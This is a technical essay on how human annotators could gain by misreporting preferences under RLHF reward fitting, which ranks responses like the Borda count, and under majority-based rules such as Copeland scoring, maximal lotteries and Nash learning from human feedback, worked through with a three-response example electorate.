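# Strategic misreporting under majority-based alternatives to reward learning

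## How comparisons become a policy, and what misreporting means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks one as better. Developers collect many of these labels, fit a numerical score (the reward) that predicts them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Fitting the reward is close to ordinary measurement when annotators broadly agree, but when they disagree it also works as a voting rule, because it has to combine conflicting labels into one score per response.

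Voters can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard reward fitting ranks responses the same way as the Borda count, a points-based voting rule, and pointed out that annotators may therefore gain by misstating their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists rules based on pairwise majorities among the possible defences and describes them as less manipulable than Borda-like averaging. The claim is plausible, but it covers several different rules, and "less manipulable" could mean either that misreporting helps annotators less often or that it helps them less when it works.

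### From one label to a policy

Fix one prompt and a finite list of candidate responses. For any two of them, y and y′, write P(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y′. A label is a single draw: one annotator, one pair, one answer. Many labels together give an estimate of P, and the majority margin follows from it:

M(y, y′) = P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y)

The margin runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when a majority prefers y.

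The end product is a policy, which is the trained model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Here, a rule is any procedure that takes the pairwise probabilities and returns a policy. Most of the methods surveyed in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) use no information about what annotators want beyond these probabilities.

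Pooling annotators' comparisons loses information about their preferences. Suppose that each annotator has a full ranking of the responses. The list of rankings, with the share of annotators holding each, is the profile. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two profiles that produce the same pooled comparisons. In the first, the rankings A over B over C, B over A over C, and C over A over B are each held by a third of the annotators. In the second, two thirds rank A over B over C and one third rank C over B over A. In both profiles, two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, but B is the favourite of a third of them in the first and of nobody in the second.

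The same paper contains a small electorate on which the rules are easy to compare:

| Share of annotators | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 30% | A over B over C |
| 45% | B over A over C |
| 25% | C over A over B |

Kim and colleagues made the numbers up for a proof, so the example is evidence of what can happen, not of what annotators are like. Response A beats B by 55 to 45, with support from the 30% and the 25%. A and B each beat C by 75 to 25. The margins are therefore 0.10 for A over B and 0.50 for both A and B over C. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other by majority. A is one here, even though B has more first places. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

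### Reward fitting and the Borda score

Most reward fitting uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a reward r and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend only on the difference in rewards:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Fitting means finding the rewards under which the observed labels are most probable. That amounts to minimising

L(r) = −Σ P(y ≻ y′) · log σ(r(y) − r(y′))

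where the sum runs over ordered pairs and each pair has a weight equal to how often it comes up for comparison. Then comes maximisation. With no brake, the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and the best policy then has the form

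π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(β·r(y))

with a larger β for a weaker penalty.

For the electorate above, the fit gives A a reward of 1.17, B 1.03 and C 0. Only differences in reward matter, so C can serve as the zero point. If the reference policy gives each response a third of the probability, the trained policy with β = 1 answers A 46% of the time, B 40% and C 14%. With β = 10 it answers A about 81% of the time and B nearly all the rest. The rewards are the same in both cases, which is why Halpern and colleagues warn that a small gap in reward can shift a lot of probability when β is large.

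The Borda score needs no model. It adds up how often annotators prefer a response to each of its rivals:

Borda(y) = Σ P(y ≻ y′), summed over all y′ other than y

With three responses, this is the same as having each annotator give two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. A scores 0.55 + 0.75 = 1.30, B scores 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.20, and C scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Some authors average over the rivals instead of summing, which gives the same order.

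Under certain conditions, these two procedures put the responses in the same order. The theorem assumes that the developer knows P exactly for every pair, as if labels were unlimited, that the reward of each response can take any value independently of the others, and that both responses in a comparison come from one fixed sampling distribution D. Then, at any finite minimum r̂ of the loss, r̂(y) > r̂(y′) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(y′). The Borda score of y is now the average of P(y ≻ z) over responses z drawn from D, with a comparison of a response with itself counted as a tie.

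The proof takes one derivative. Nudge r(y) and hold the other rewards still. The slope of the loss is proportional to the average, over z drawn from D, of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z). At a minimum the slope is zero, so

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r̂(y) − r̂(z))

The left side is the response's actual average win rate, and the right side is the win rate that the fitted rewards predict. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r̂(z)) over z. The function f is the same for every response, and it strictly increases with t because σ is strictly increasing. Since Borda(y) = f(r̂(y)), one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted reward.

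In the three-response electorate, the identity preserves each response's total but not the results of individual contests. The fitted rewards predict that A beats B 53.6% of the time (the true rate is 55%), that A beats C 76.4% of the time and that B beats C 73.6% of the time (the true rate is 75% for both). Each prediction is off by 1.4 points, yet the predicted totals exactly match the true totals of 1.30, 1.20 and 0.50. Majority rules use the individual contests rather than the totals.

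Real pipelines break these conditions, some of them badly. Labels are sparse, and one neural network scores all responses through shared parameters, so the rewards can't vary independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues for rewards that must be a linear function of fixed features. In some cases every annotator prefers one response but the learned reward ranks the other higher, which the Borda count never does. The sampling distribution also matters. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward is an implicit comparison with the other responses in the training data, so changing the data can change the reward even if nobody's preferences change. The loss may also have no finite minimum, because if annotators are unanimous about a response, its reward can grow without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues add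 a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a unique optimum, and assume that all pairs are equally likely to be sampled. They also tested the theorem on synthetic data, with alternatives on a line from 0 to 1 and a hidden factor that affected only those at 0.8 and above. The learned scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from average utility. Because this is a toy setting, the result is better evidence for the mathematics than for how a large reward model behaves.

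Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the theorem into the debate on RLHF but didn't discover it, and they credit similar results to Rajkumar and Agarwal in 2014. Halpern and colleagues trace the zero-slope identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952 and Ford in 1957, each assuming that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. Anderson and colleagues came closest to the modern statement in 2009. The modern version is the one that matters when annotators disagree, because it holds for any pairwise probabilities.

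### Rules built on majorities

The Copeland score counts victories:

Copeland(y) = the number of responses y′ with M(y, y′) > 0

A has two wins, B has one and C has none. The size of a majority doesn't matter, so A's narrow win over B counts as much as its wide win over C. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent training pipelines replace split opinions with a single majority-vote label before they fit the reward, and that step turns the Borda ranking into a Copeland ranking, which counts wins in this way.

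Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Munos and colleagues describe three equally common types of people, each with a firm preference about a different pair of responses and indifferent about the other two pairs. Overall, two thirds favour the second response over the first, two thirds the first over the third, and two thirds the third over the second. No response beats both of the others, and all three have the same Copeland score.

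A maximal lottery deals with cycles by returning a probability distribution instead of a single response. Picture a game in which two players each name a response without seeing the other's choice, and the first player receives the majority margin of their response over the opponent's. The second player pays it, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, since M(y, y′) = −M(y′, y), and neither side has an advantage. A lottery p is maximal if it never loses on average, whatever lottery q the opponent plays:

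Σ p(y) · M(y, y′) · q(y′) ≥ 0 for every q, summed over all y and y′

For the running electorate the payoffs to the first player are:

| First player names | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| B | −0.10 | 0 | +0.50 |
| C | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

The row for A has no negative entry, so always naming A never loses on average. Any lottery that gives B or C some probability loses, on average, to an opponent who always names A. The maximal lottery therefore puts all its probability on A. In the cycle of Munos and colleagues, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third.

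*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) describes the basic properties of maximal lotteries. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. It is unique for almost every profile, and always when the number of voters is odd, and linear programming finds it efficiently. If one alternative beats every other in a majority contest (a strict Condorcet winner), the lottery puts all its probability on that alternative. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn worked it out in detail in 1984.

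Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced, trains towards this lottery. Its players are whole policies. The payoff P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that annotators prefer a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′, and the target is the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

A win probability equals (1 + expected margin)/2, so for a single prompt, a finite list of responses and no penalty, the solution is the maximal lottery. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so training approaches the equilibrium by play. Developers first train a preference model to predict which of two responses people prefer. The policy then generates responses against an opponent, in one version a blend of the current policy and the model it started from, and learns from the predicted preferences.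 With unlimited data, a preference model, unlike a reward, does not depend on which pairs people happened to compare. Practical versions keep a KL penalty, so their target policy is not quite the maximal lottery.

On honest reports the rules agree:

| Rule | A | B | C | Outcome without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward | 1.17 | 1.03 | 0 | A |
| Borda score | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.50 | A |
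| Copeland score | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Maximal lottery, target of NLHF | 100% | 0% | 0% | A |

### What counts as a misreport

The 45% who favour B get their second choice under every one of these rules, so they have a motive to misreport. Suppose they report B over C over A. This is called burying, because they rank a strong rival of their favourite below its true place. A B supporter flips the answer only when comparing A with C, and answers every comparison that involves B honestly. Kim and colleagues use this lie to show that misreporting can make B win under Borda scoring.

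A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can ever gain by such means. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the condition for RLHF. Let D_i be the data annotator i supplies when honest, D̃_i the data under some false report, D_−i everyone else's data, and u_i(π) the value of a policy to annotator i. The rule is strategyproof if

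u_i(π(D_i, D_−i)) ≥ u_i(π(D̃_i, D_−i))

for every annotator, every false report and every possible D_−i, on average over the randomness in the labels. It is ε-strategyproof, or approximately strategyproof, if the inequality holds once ε comes off the right-hand side, so that a lie can pay, but never by more than ε. The number means little without the scale of the utilities: an ε of 0.1 is modest if they run from 0 to 100 and large if they run from 0 to 1. In this definition annotators care about the final policy, not about the reward model in between. That seems the right choice, since the policy is what people live with.

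A ranking does not fully determine a person's utilities. Someone who ranks B over A over C may or may not prefer getting A for certain to a coin toss between B and C. This hardly matters when a rule returns a single response, but when it returns a lottery, whether someone benefits from misreporting can depend on that preference. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the probability that a group's favourite is chosen, which leaves out how people feel about their second choice.

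Many wrong labels are not misreports in this sense, because annotators make mistakes. In the Bradley-Terry model, even an honest annotator sometimes picks the worse response. A lie is therefore hard to define label by label, since an annotator who notices a mistake and flips the answer has improved the data. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead define a misreporting annotator as one who answers throughout as if they had a different reward function, with the same random error as an honest annotator. Noise and disagreement can look the same in pooled data. A 55 to 45 split may come from two groups with firm views or from annotators who are each unsure, and Siththaranjan and colleagues treat both as cases of "hidden context", information that affects the labels but is not available to the model.

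Methods that correct for annotator error don't automatically work against strategic misreporting. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that estimates how often each annotator gives each label when the true preference is something else, and turns this into a reliability score between 0 and 1. The method assumes that every comparison has a true answer. If the 45% bury A, then 70% of reports place C above A, and a procedure that infers the truth from pooled labels will tend to give lower reliability scores to the 30% who honestly report the opposite. *Users as Annotators* (2025) addresses a different problem, low effort. It proposes showing users responses from two models of known unequal quality and giving more weight to users who prefer the better model's output. That should catch people who click at random, but someone who lies to steer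 the model has every reason to read carefully, and will fail the check only if it includes the pair they want to distort.

An annotator may also have no true preference to misreport. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labels often express no real preference, and that researchers should establish whether one exists before they worry about how to combine it with others. Strategyproofness doesn't apply to such labels, because it is defined by comparing a report with a true preference.

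Adversarial corruption is the closest problem to misreporting. Research on it assumes that an attacker controls some fraction of the data, and designs training methods that withstand the manipulation. The attacker may have any goal, but a strategic annotator wants a policy they prefer, so changing the rule can remove their reason to lie, which it can't do for an attacker who only wants to cause damage. Robust methods also usually assume that only a minority of the data is bad, while in the running electorate nearly half of the annotators have the same motive to misreport.

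### One liar or many, and what a liar has to know

Strategyproofness concerns one annotator at a time, but a successful joint lie by the 45% in the example also violates it. In an electorate of 20 split 6, 9 and 5, A leads B by 26 Borda points to 24. Each B supporter who buries A lowers A's score by one point, so one liar doesn't change the winner, but three make B win. If the three switch one after another, the result starts at A and ends at B, so at some step a single person's switch must have improved the outcome for that person, given what everybody else was reporting by then. That step violates strategyproofness, which has to hold whatever the others report, lies included. The argument works for any group with identical utilities. If no member can ever gain more than ε alone, then m of them together cannot gain more than m times ε, which may still be a lot for a large group.

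Coalitions of people who want different things are harder to guard against. Random dictatorship, which draws one annotator by lot and returns their favourite response, is strategyproof, but two annotators can still gain by misreporting together. Suppose one favours A, the other favours C, and both think B is nearly as good as their own favourite and much better than the other's. If they report honestly, they get A or C with equal probability. If both name B instead, they get B for certain, which they both prefer. Brandl and colleagues note that no rule can prevent all such joint misreporting if it also gives zero probability to any response that everyone ranks below the same alternative.

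Kim and colleagues measure group influence differently. They require that a group with population share w never push its favourite's probability above γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and the two constants sum to 1, so that only a group comprising the whole population could be sure of getting its way. They note that this does not limit anyone's incentive to misreport. A 60% majority that wins outright on honest labels violates the requirement. The measure concerns over-representation, and a rule can do badly on it without giving anyone a reason to lie.

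Under a strategyproof rule, an annotator can do their best without knowing anything about the others, but a B supporter who hopes to gain by lying needs to know a lot. They have to understand how the training combines labels and know that A is the rival to beat. They must also be fairly sure that C, the outcome they like least, is too weak to win with the extra support. They have to expect a close count if they act alone, or trust that enough others will go along if they act as a group. They also have to recognise when a comparison gives them a chance to misreport, since they see two texts on a screen and not a ballot with three names on it.

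*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* asserts that annotators are strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule, so the claim applies only to annotators who understand it. Siththaranjan and colleagues took the incentive to misreport from the voting literature, not from annotators' behaviour. When a rule fails the definition, there is some set of reports by other people for which an annotator would gain by lying. The definition does not cover how often an annotator meets such a set and could tell that they had.

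## Misreporting when comparisons are fitted to a single reward

B's supporters can usefully falsify only the label between A and C. They rank B above everything else, so their labels involving B already favour it as much as they can.

### From a flipped label to a different answer

Each label adds one term to the loss. When an annotator picks y over y′, training pushes r(y) up and r(y′) down by the same amount, which equals the probability that the current rewards gave to the opposite answer:

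push = 1 − σ(r(y) − r(y′))

Suppose the current rewards give A a 76% chance of beating C. An honest label for A raises A's reward by 0.24 and lowers C's by 0.24. A false label for C lowers A's reward by 0.76 and raises C's by 0.76. For each response, the two changes differ by exactly 1, whatever the current rewards are, because a flipped label takes one win from A and gives it to C. At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted wins must equal its reported wins, so A's reward has to fall until its predicted wins match the lower count.

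When all 45% lie, A's reported win rate against C drops from 75% to 30%, and the win rates for the other two pairs don't change.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score, honest | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| Borda score, A buried | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Fitted reward, honest | 1.17 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Fitted reward, A buried | −0.14 | 0.34 | 0 |

Before the misreporting, a policy that simply maximises reward always answered A. It now always answers B, so the 45% are certain to get their favourite. Kim and colleagues use this outcome to show that Borda scoring violates their limit on group influence for every choice of the limit's two constants.

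B's supporters don't need to coordinate closely or worry about too many of them lying, provided that everyone else is honest. A's score falls by the share of annotators who bury it, so B takes the lead once more than 10% of annotators do so. C would overtake B only if more than 70% buried A, and only 45% support B.

A KL penalty makes the lie less attractive. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, as before, and a B supporter values B at 1, C at 0 and A at some number a in between. With β = 10, burying A raises B's probability from 19% to 96%, and the lie benefits the supporter unless a is above about 0.96. With β = 1, burying A raises B's probability only from 40% to 43%, while the probability of C, the response they like least, rises from 14% to 31%. The lie then benefits only supporters who think A is nearly as bad as C, with a below about 0.16. The false labels and the fitted rewards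 are the same in both cases.

### Why a comparison without B helps B

The lie leaves B's Borda score unchanged at 1.20. B wins because A's score falls. That score depends on A's record against every other response, including those that nobody expects to win, so the lie lowers it by giving C points that would otherwise go to A.

After the lie, 55% of reports still prefer A to B, yet the fitted rewards predict that B beats A 62% of the time. The reported majorities now form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). Assigning one number to each response can't reproduce a cycle, so the fit has to reverse at least one majority, and it reverses the one between A and B. The fit still matches each response's total wins, but its prediction for each pair is off by about 17 percentage points, compared with 1.4 on the honest labels.

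An annotator who ranks more responses at once can falsify more comparisons with a single ranking. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, quote OpenAI's description of its labelling for an earlier generation of models, in which an annotator ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. An annotator who moves a rival from second place to last among nine flips seven of the rival's eight comparisons. The annotator also sees the whole list at once, which makes the opportunity much easier to spot than in a stream of separate pairs.

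Burying can hurt both sides when both do it. Suppose the 30% who favour A also bury their rival and report A over C over B. The Borda scores become 0.85 for A, 0.90 for B and 1.25 for C, so the policy gives everyone C, the response that 75% of them like least. The A supporters can even protect A by burying B, if the B supporters know about it. Burying A can then no longer make B win, and if enough B supporters try it, they get C, so they do best by reporting honestly. The incentive to bury therefore depends on what each group expects of the other, and someone who misjudges this can do worse than by telling the truth.

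### Copies of a response

So far A, B and C have each made up a third of the responses sampled for comparison. The Borda score is an average over that sample, so changing the sample changes the score. Let c be the share of sampled responses that are C or a paraphrase of it. On honest labels A's average win rate exceeds B's by 0.05 · (1 − c), because A does five points better than B against an opponent of type A or B and equally well against C. If a share x of annotators buries A, then A loses x · c. B overtakes A when

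x > 0.05 · (1 − c) / c

| Share of C in the sample | Share of annotators whose burying A produces a tie |
|---|---|
| 10% | 45% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 33% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 67% | 2.5% |

If C is rare in the sample, B's supporters can only force a tie even if they all misreport, but if paraphrases of C make up half the sample, B can win with just over one annotator in twenty misreporting.

Adding a copy can also change the winner when nobody lies. Suppose B′ is a slightly clumsier wording of B, and every annotator ranks it directly below B. With B′ added, B scores 0.45 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.20 and A scores 0.55 + 0.55 + 0.75 = 1.85, so B wins. If annotators split evenly between the two wordings, B scores only 1.70 and A stays ahead. The winner changes once more than 65% of annotators prefer the original wording, which is plausible if the copy has a visible flaw.

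Halpern and colleagues expect this situation to be common with language models, whose samples tend to cluster around a few answers that differ in wording, order or length. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to detect. The survey describes a formal test by Procaccia and colleagues called robustness to approximate clones. A method passes if, when a new response is close enough to an existing one under some measure of distance, the two get almost the same reward and the rewards of all the earlier responses barely change. Procaccia and colleagues use the Borda connection to prove that standard Bradley-Terry fitting fails this test.

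They also propose a repair that weights each candidate response by the chance that it is the nearest candidate to a random point in the space of possible responses. The fit multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses in it. Responses in a crowded region share that region's weight, so a new paraphrase of C splits C's influence and adds almost nothing to it. If the three original answers represent regions of equal size, the share of annotators needed for a successful lie stays near 10% however many paraphrases of C are added.

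The proof uses a small penalty on large rewards and assumes that preferences change gradually with distance, so annotators must be almost evenly split between two nearly identical texts. If everyone notices and dislikes a one-word slip in B′, that assumption fails and the theorem does not cover the example above. Halpern and colleagues are also clear that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen numerical representation of the texts and measure of distance.

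Annotators judge the pairs they are given and can't add another paraphrase of C to the pool. Whoever generates and filters the responses can, and probably does so without thinking of it as a decision about voting power. A developer could deliberately steer the reward this way even if every annotator answered honestly, and a rule that made lying useless for annotators wouldn't necessarily prevent this. But the two kinds of influence interact, because the sample of responses determines how many annotators must lie to change the outcome.

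### When one person labels each pair

All of this assumes that the reward is fitted to fractions such as 55% and 75%. Xiao and colleagues object that developers rarely collect enough labels per pair to compute such fractions. A second label for every pair would double the cost of annotation, so usually only one person labels each pair. Xiao and colleagues prove that with one label per pair, reward fitting is Condorcet-consistent and recovers the full majority ranking whenever the labels contain one.

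With one label per pair, every win rate is either 0 or 1, so the Borda score becomes a count of wins. A response that wins all its comparisons has the highest possible count and gets the highest reward. The theorem assumes exactly one label for every pair of responses to the prompt and a reward that can take any value for each response. The labels may come from different people and contradict one another.

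The Condorcet winner in this theorem, however, is the winner *in the collected labels*, which need not be the winner among the annotators. In the running electorate, let a randomly drawn annotator label each of the three pairs, with a separate draw each time:

| Result in the three labels | Honest | 45% bury A |
|---|---|---|
| A wins both its comparisons | 41.3% | 16.5% |
| B wins both | 33.8% | 33.8% |
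| C wins both | 6.3% | 17.5% |
| Cycle | 18.8% | 32.3% |

A majority of the annotators prefers A to each rival, but A wins outright in only 41% of the honest datasets. Condorcet consistency with respect to three labels therefore gives little assurance that the result reflects what the population wants.

Single labels do weaken the incentive to bury, but not for the reason given in the theorem. Burying can now only turn a win for A into a cycle or a win for C, or a cycle into a win for C, so it gives B no extra outright wins. In a cycle all three fitted rewards are equal, so the reference policy determines the choice. If that policy is uniform, burying raises B's overall chance from 40% to 44.5% and C's from 12.5% to about 28%. On the earlier scale, a B supporter gains from burying only if a is below 0.22, whereas with pooled labels and a maximising policy every B supporter gained.

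Under the theorem's assumptions, if one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, as in the labelling that OpenAI described, they have no incentive to misreport on that prompt. The fitted reward follows their ranking, so B wins whether they put A second or last. Under the same assumptions, the worry about misreporting under Borda is also much smaller when different people label the pairs.

The assumptions hold for one prompt with freely adjustable rewards. A real reward model learns shared parameters from many thousands of prompts, many of them similar. If different annotators label similar pairs, the same parameters have to fit all their answers, and the rewards should again depend on something like the pooled fractions. Xiao and colleagues don't analyse this case, but it seems closer to large-scale training, where the purpose of a reward model is to generalise from one prompt to another.

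Condorcet winners also become rarer as the number of responses grows. If annotators were evenly split on every pair and a different person labelled each pair, the chance that one of nine responses would win all its comparisons would be 9/256, or about 3.5%. Xiao and colleagues cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that, with only three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites the same work for the claim that cycles become nearly certain as the number of annotators grows. A Condorcet winner can still exist when there is a cycle among the other responses, so these results weaken the promise of a full majority ranking more than the promise about the winner.

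Xiao and colleagues call the consistency of current practice "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels. If developers can afford several labels per pair and use them all in the fit, the result again depends on the fraction of labels favouring each response, and burying can work again. Xiao and colleagues propose reducing each pair to its majority label before fitting, which makes the fit rank responses by Copeland score.

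### Decisive annotators and sampled answers

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) keep the pooled labels. They find that, under their assumptions, ordinary reward fitting is strategyproof when annotators are decisive, meaning they always pick the answer they prefer.

Their model of deployment is a series of choices between two answers. Each such query z has a vector α_z, the difference between the two answers' features. Annotator n has a preference vector θ_n, and the product α_z·θ_n is how much more that person values the first answer than the second. A trained model with parameters θ picks the first answer with probability σ(α_z·θ). The paper condenses everything that matters for welfare into one vector, the model's *impact*:

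ψ(θ) = average over queries of (σ(α_z·θ) − ½) · α_z

Annotator n's welfare, measured against a model that tosses a coin, is θ_n·ψ(θ).

Now write μ_z for the share of labels on query z that favour the first answer. If training and deployment use the same mix of queries, the fitted parameters θ̂ satisfy

ψ(θ̂) = average over queries of (μ_z − ½) · α_z

The proof uses the same zero-slope condition as the Borda theorem. The trained model gives everyone the same welfare as one that answers each query by copying a randomly drawn annotator's label. A decisive annotator's label on a query then affects their welfare only through that query, and their best label is the honest one.

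The running example satisfies these assumptions if the model faces each of the three pairs equally often and each response has its own feature. Burying A makes the fitted model choose B over A 62% of the time, up from 46%. B supporters like this change, but the model also chooses B over C 58% of the time, down from 74%, and A over C 47% of the time, down from 76%. These losses always outweigh the gain, because the total change in a B supporter's welfare over the three queries is exactly −0.45a, where 0.45 is the shift in label frequency between A and C, and a is what A is worth to them compared with C.

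The same false labels and fitted rewards therefore made B certain to win at the start of this section but hurt B's supporters here. The results differ only because the rewards are used differently after the fit. A policy that maximises reward picks the top response from the whole list, so B's supporters never face the damaged choice between B and C. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, they face it a third of the time.

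Annotators who are not perfectly decisive can also gain by exaggerating their preferences. An annotator who values one answer by g more than the other would honestly pick it with probability σ(ηg), where η measures how consistently people's labels follow their preferences, but can gain by answering as if g were larger. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating more always helps more, so no best report exists. This happens because the logistic curve σ turns strength of preference into label frequency, and an annotator can always push that frequency closer to 100%.

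That room closes quickly. For an annotator who supplies a share λ of the labels, the most that exaggeration can add on a query works out as

λ · g · σ(−ηg)

With η = 1, the formula above gives about 0.27λ for a gap of 1 and 0.03λ for a gap of 5. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a similar general bound, in which the distance between the honest outcome and the strategyproof limit shrinks exponentially with η times each annotator's smallest gap. This bound looks weak when there are many queries, because the smallest gap can then be tiny, but an annotator who is nearly indifferent on a query has little at stake in it. The formula never exceeds about 0.28λ/η for any gap.

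The theorem suits a system that chooses between two given options from a known mix of cases. Three of the paper's four datasets involve choices of this kind, in kidney allocation, food donation and trolley problems. The fourth contains preferences over language-model responses from 2,387 annotators. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how welfare was distributed across people on all four datasets, but did not test whether anyone could gain by lying. They list the linear features and the known query distribution as limitations.

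For a chatbot, the harder assumption to accept is that the model samples between two answers with the fitted probabilities. A chatbot writes one reply out of a vast number of possible ones, and reinforcement learning moves it towards those with the highest reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who study the training pipeline itself, find that even one strategic annotator can badly degrade reward-based methods. Perfectly decisive annotators gain nothing by exaggerating, but the 45% in the running example are already perfectly decisive and can still get B by burying A if the policy maximises reward.

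## Misreporting when one response beats every other by majority

Under reward fitting, burying A works because it lowers A's total. A Condorcet-consistent rule picks A regardless of totals, as long as A beats every other response by majority. B's supporters can't reduce A's majority over B by misreporting, because they already rank B above A.

### Why no lie can make B the Condorcet winner

Suppose A is the Condorcet winner when everyone labels honestly, and consider any group of annotators who all prefer B to A. More than half of all annotators prefer A to B, and none of them belongs to the group. They still pick A over B whatever the group reports, so B can't become the Condorcet winner. This holds whether the group is a single annotator or 45% of all annotators.

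Members of a coalition may also want different things. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, Lederer and Tausch, 2023) covers this case with a short argument. Suppose A is the Condorcet winner on honest reports, and another response X is the Condorcet winner after the coalition lies. The reported majority has changed from favouring A over X to favouring X over A, so at least one member must have switched their reported preference from A to X. That member truly prefers A, and has helped replace it with a response they like less.

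Under any Condorcet-consistent rule, then, a lie that still leaves a Condorcet winner either changes nothing or hurts one of the liars. For all the liars to gain, their reports must leave no Condorcet winner, so people who prefer B to A must make A lose to or tie with a third response. If no pair is tied, the result is a majority cycle, because every response loses to another. On a finite list, moving repeatedly from a response to one that beats it must eventually lead back to a response already visited. With only two responses, there is no third response to use, so lying never helps.

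The lie in the running example does exactly this:

| Contest | Honest | 45% bury A |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55 to 45 | 55 to 45 |
| B against C | 75 to 25 | 75 to 25 |
| A against C | 75 to 25 | 30 to 70 |

With one contest reversed, the majorities form a cycle. The reported rankings are A over B over C (30%), B over C over A (45%) and C over A over B (25%). *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses the same three rankings to illustrate Condorcet's paradox, in which annotators with consistent rankings produce a cycle of majorities. These rankings produce a cycle whenever each of the three groups is smaller than half. Nobody can tell from the labels that anyone lied, since a population in which 45% really liked A least would produce the same ones. Whether lying benefits the 45% depends on how a rule resolves the cycle, and Copeland scoring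 and maximal lotteries resolve it differently.

The lie also needs more people than it did under Borda scoring. A leads C by 75 to 25, so a quarter of all annotators must bury A before C draws level, compared with a tenth for a Borda tie between A and B. In the electorate of 20, the first four liars change nothing, the fifth produces a tie between A and C, and the sixth completes the cycle. In general, the share of annotators who must lie to bring C level with A is

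P(A ≻ C) − ½

Adding a response that nearly ties with A lowers this number, but adding paraphrases of C doesn't, although they made lying much easier under Borda scoring. If D loses to A by only 51 to 49, and B's supporters honestly rank D below A, just over 1% of annotators can stop A from beating every other response by falsely ranking D above it. A long list of good candidates is more likely to contain a response like D than a short one.

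The proof also requires decisive annotators, who always pick the response they prefer. Suppose 60% of annotators mildly prefer B to A and pick it 70% of the time, while the other 40% strongly prefer A and always pick it. A then wins with 58% of the labels. If the 60% start picking B every time, B wins with 60%, even though nobody has reported a preference they don't hold. The proof doesn't rule this out, though it is debatable whether it counts as manipulation, since most annotators preferred B all along.

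### What strategyproof rules look like when a Condorcet winner always exists

Brandt and colleagues call the set of all profiles with a Condorcet winner the Condorcet domain, and the rule that returns this winner the Condorcet rule. If the profile must lie in this domain whether reports are honest or false, then by the argument above the Condorcet rule is strategyproof, for groups as well as individuals. When preferences are unrestricted, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that dictatorships are the only strategyproof deterministic rules that can return each of three or more responses. Campbell and Kelly showed in 2003 that on the Condorcet domain, with an odd number of voters, the Condorcet rule is the only such rule that is not a dictatorship.

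Brandt and colleagues extend this to rules that return lotteries. They compare lotteries by stochastic dominance, under which one lottery is at least as good as another for an annotator if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that fits the annotator's ranking. A rule is strategyproof if honesty always gives an annotator a lottery at least as good as any they could get by lying. For an odd number of annotators, they prove that among rules under which every response can win with certainty on some profile, the strategyproof ones on the Condorcet domain are exactly the fixed mixtures of the Condorcet rule and random dictatorship. For example, a rule might return the Condorcet winner 80% of the time and a randomly drawn annotator's favourite the other 20%. In the running example, this rule would return A 86% of the time, B 9% and C 5%.

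Requiring that no group of annotators can gain by misreporting rules out the mixtures. Random dictatorship fails this requirement when two annotators agree to name a compromise. Brandt and colleagues prove that only the Condorcet rule and dictatorships meet it on the Condorcet domain, whether the number of annotators is odd or even.

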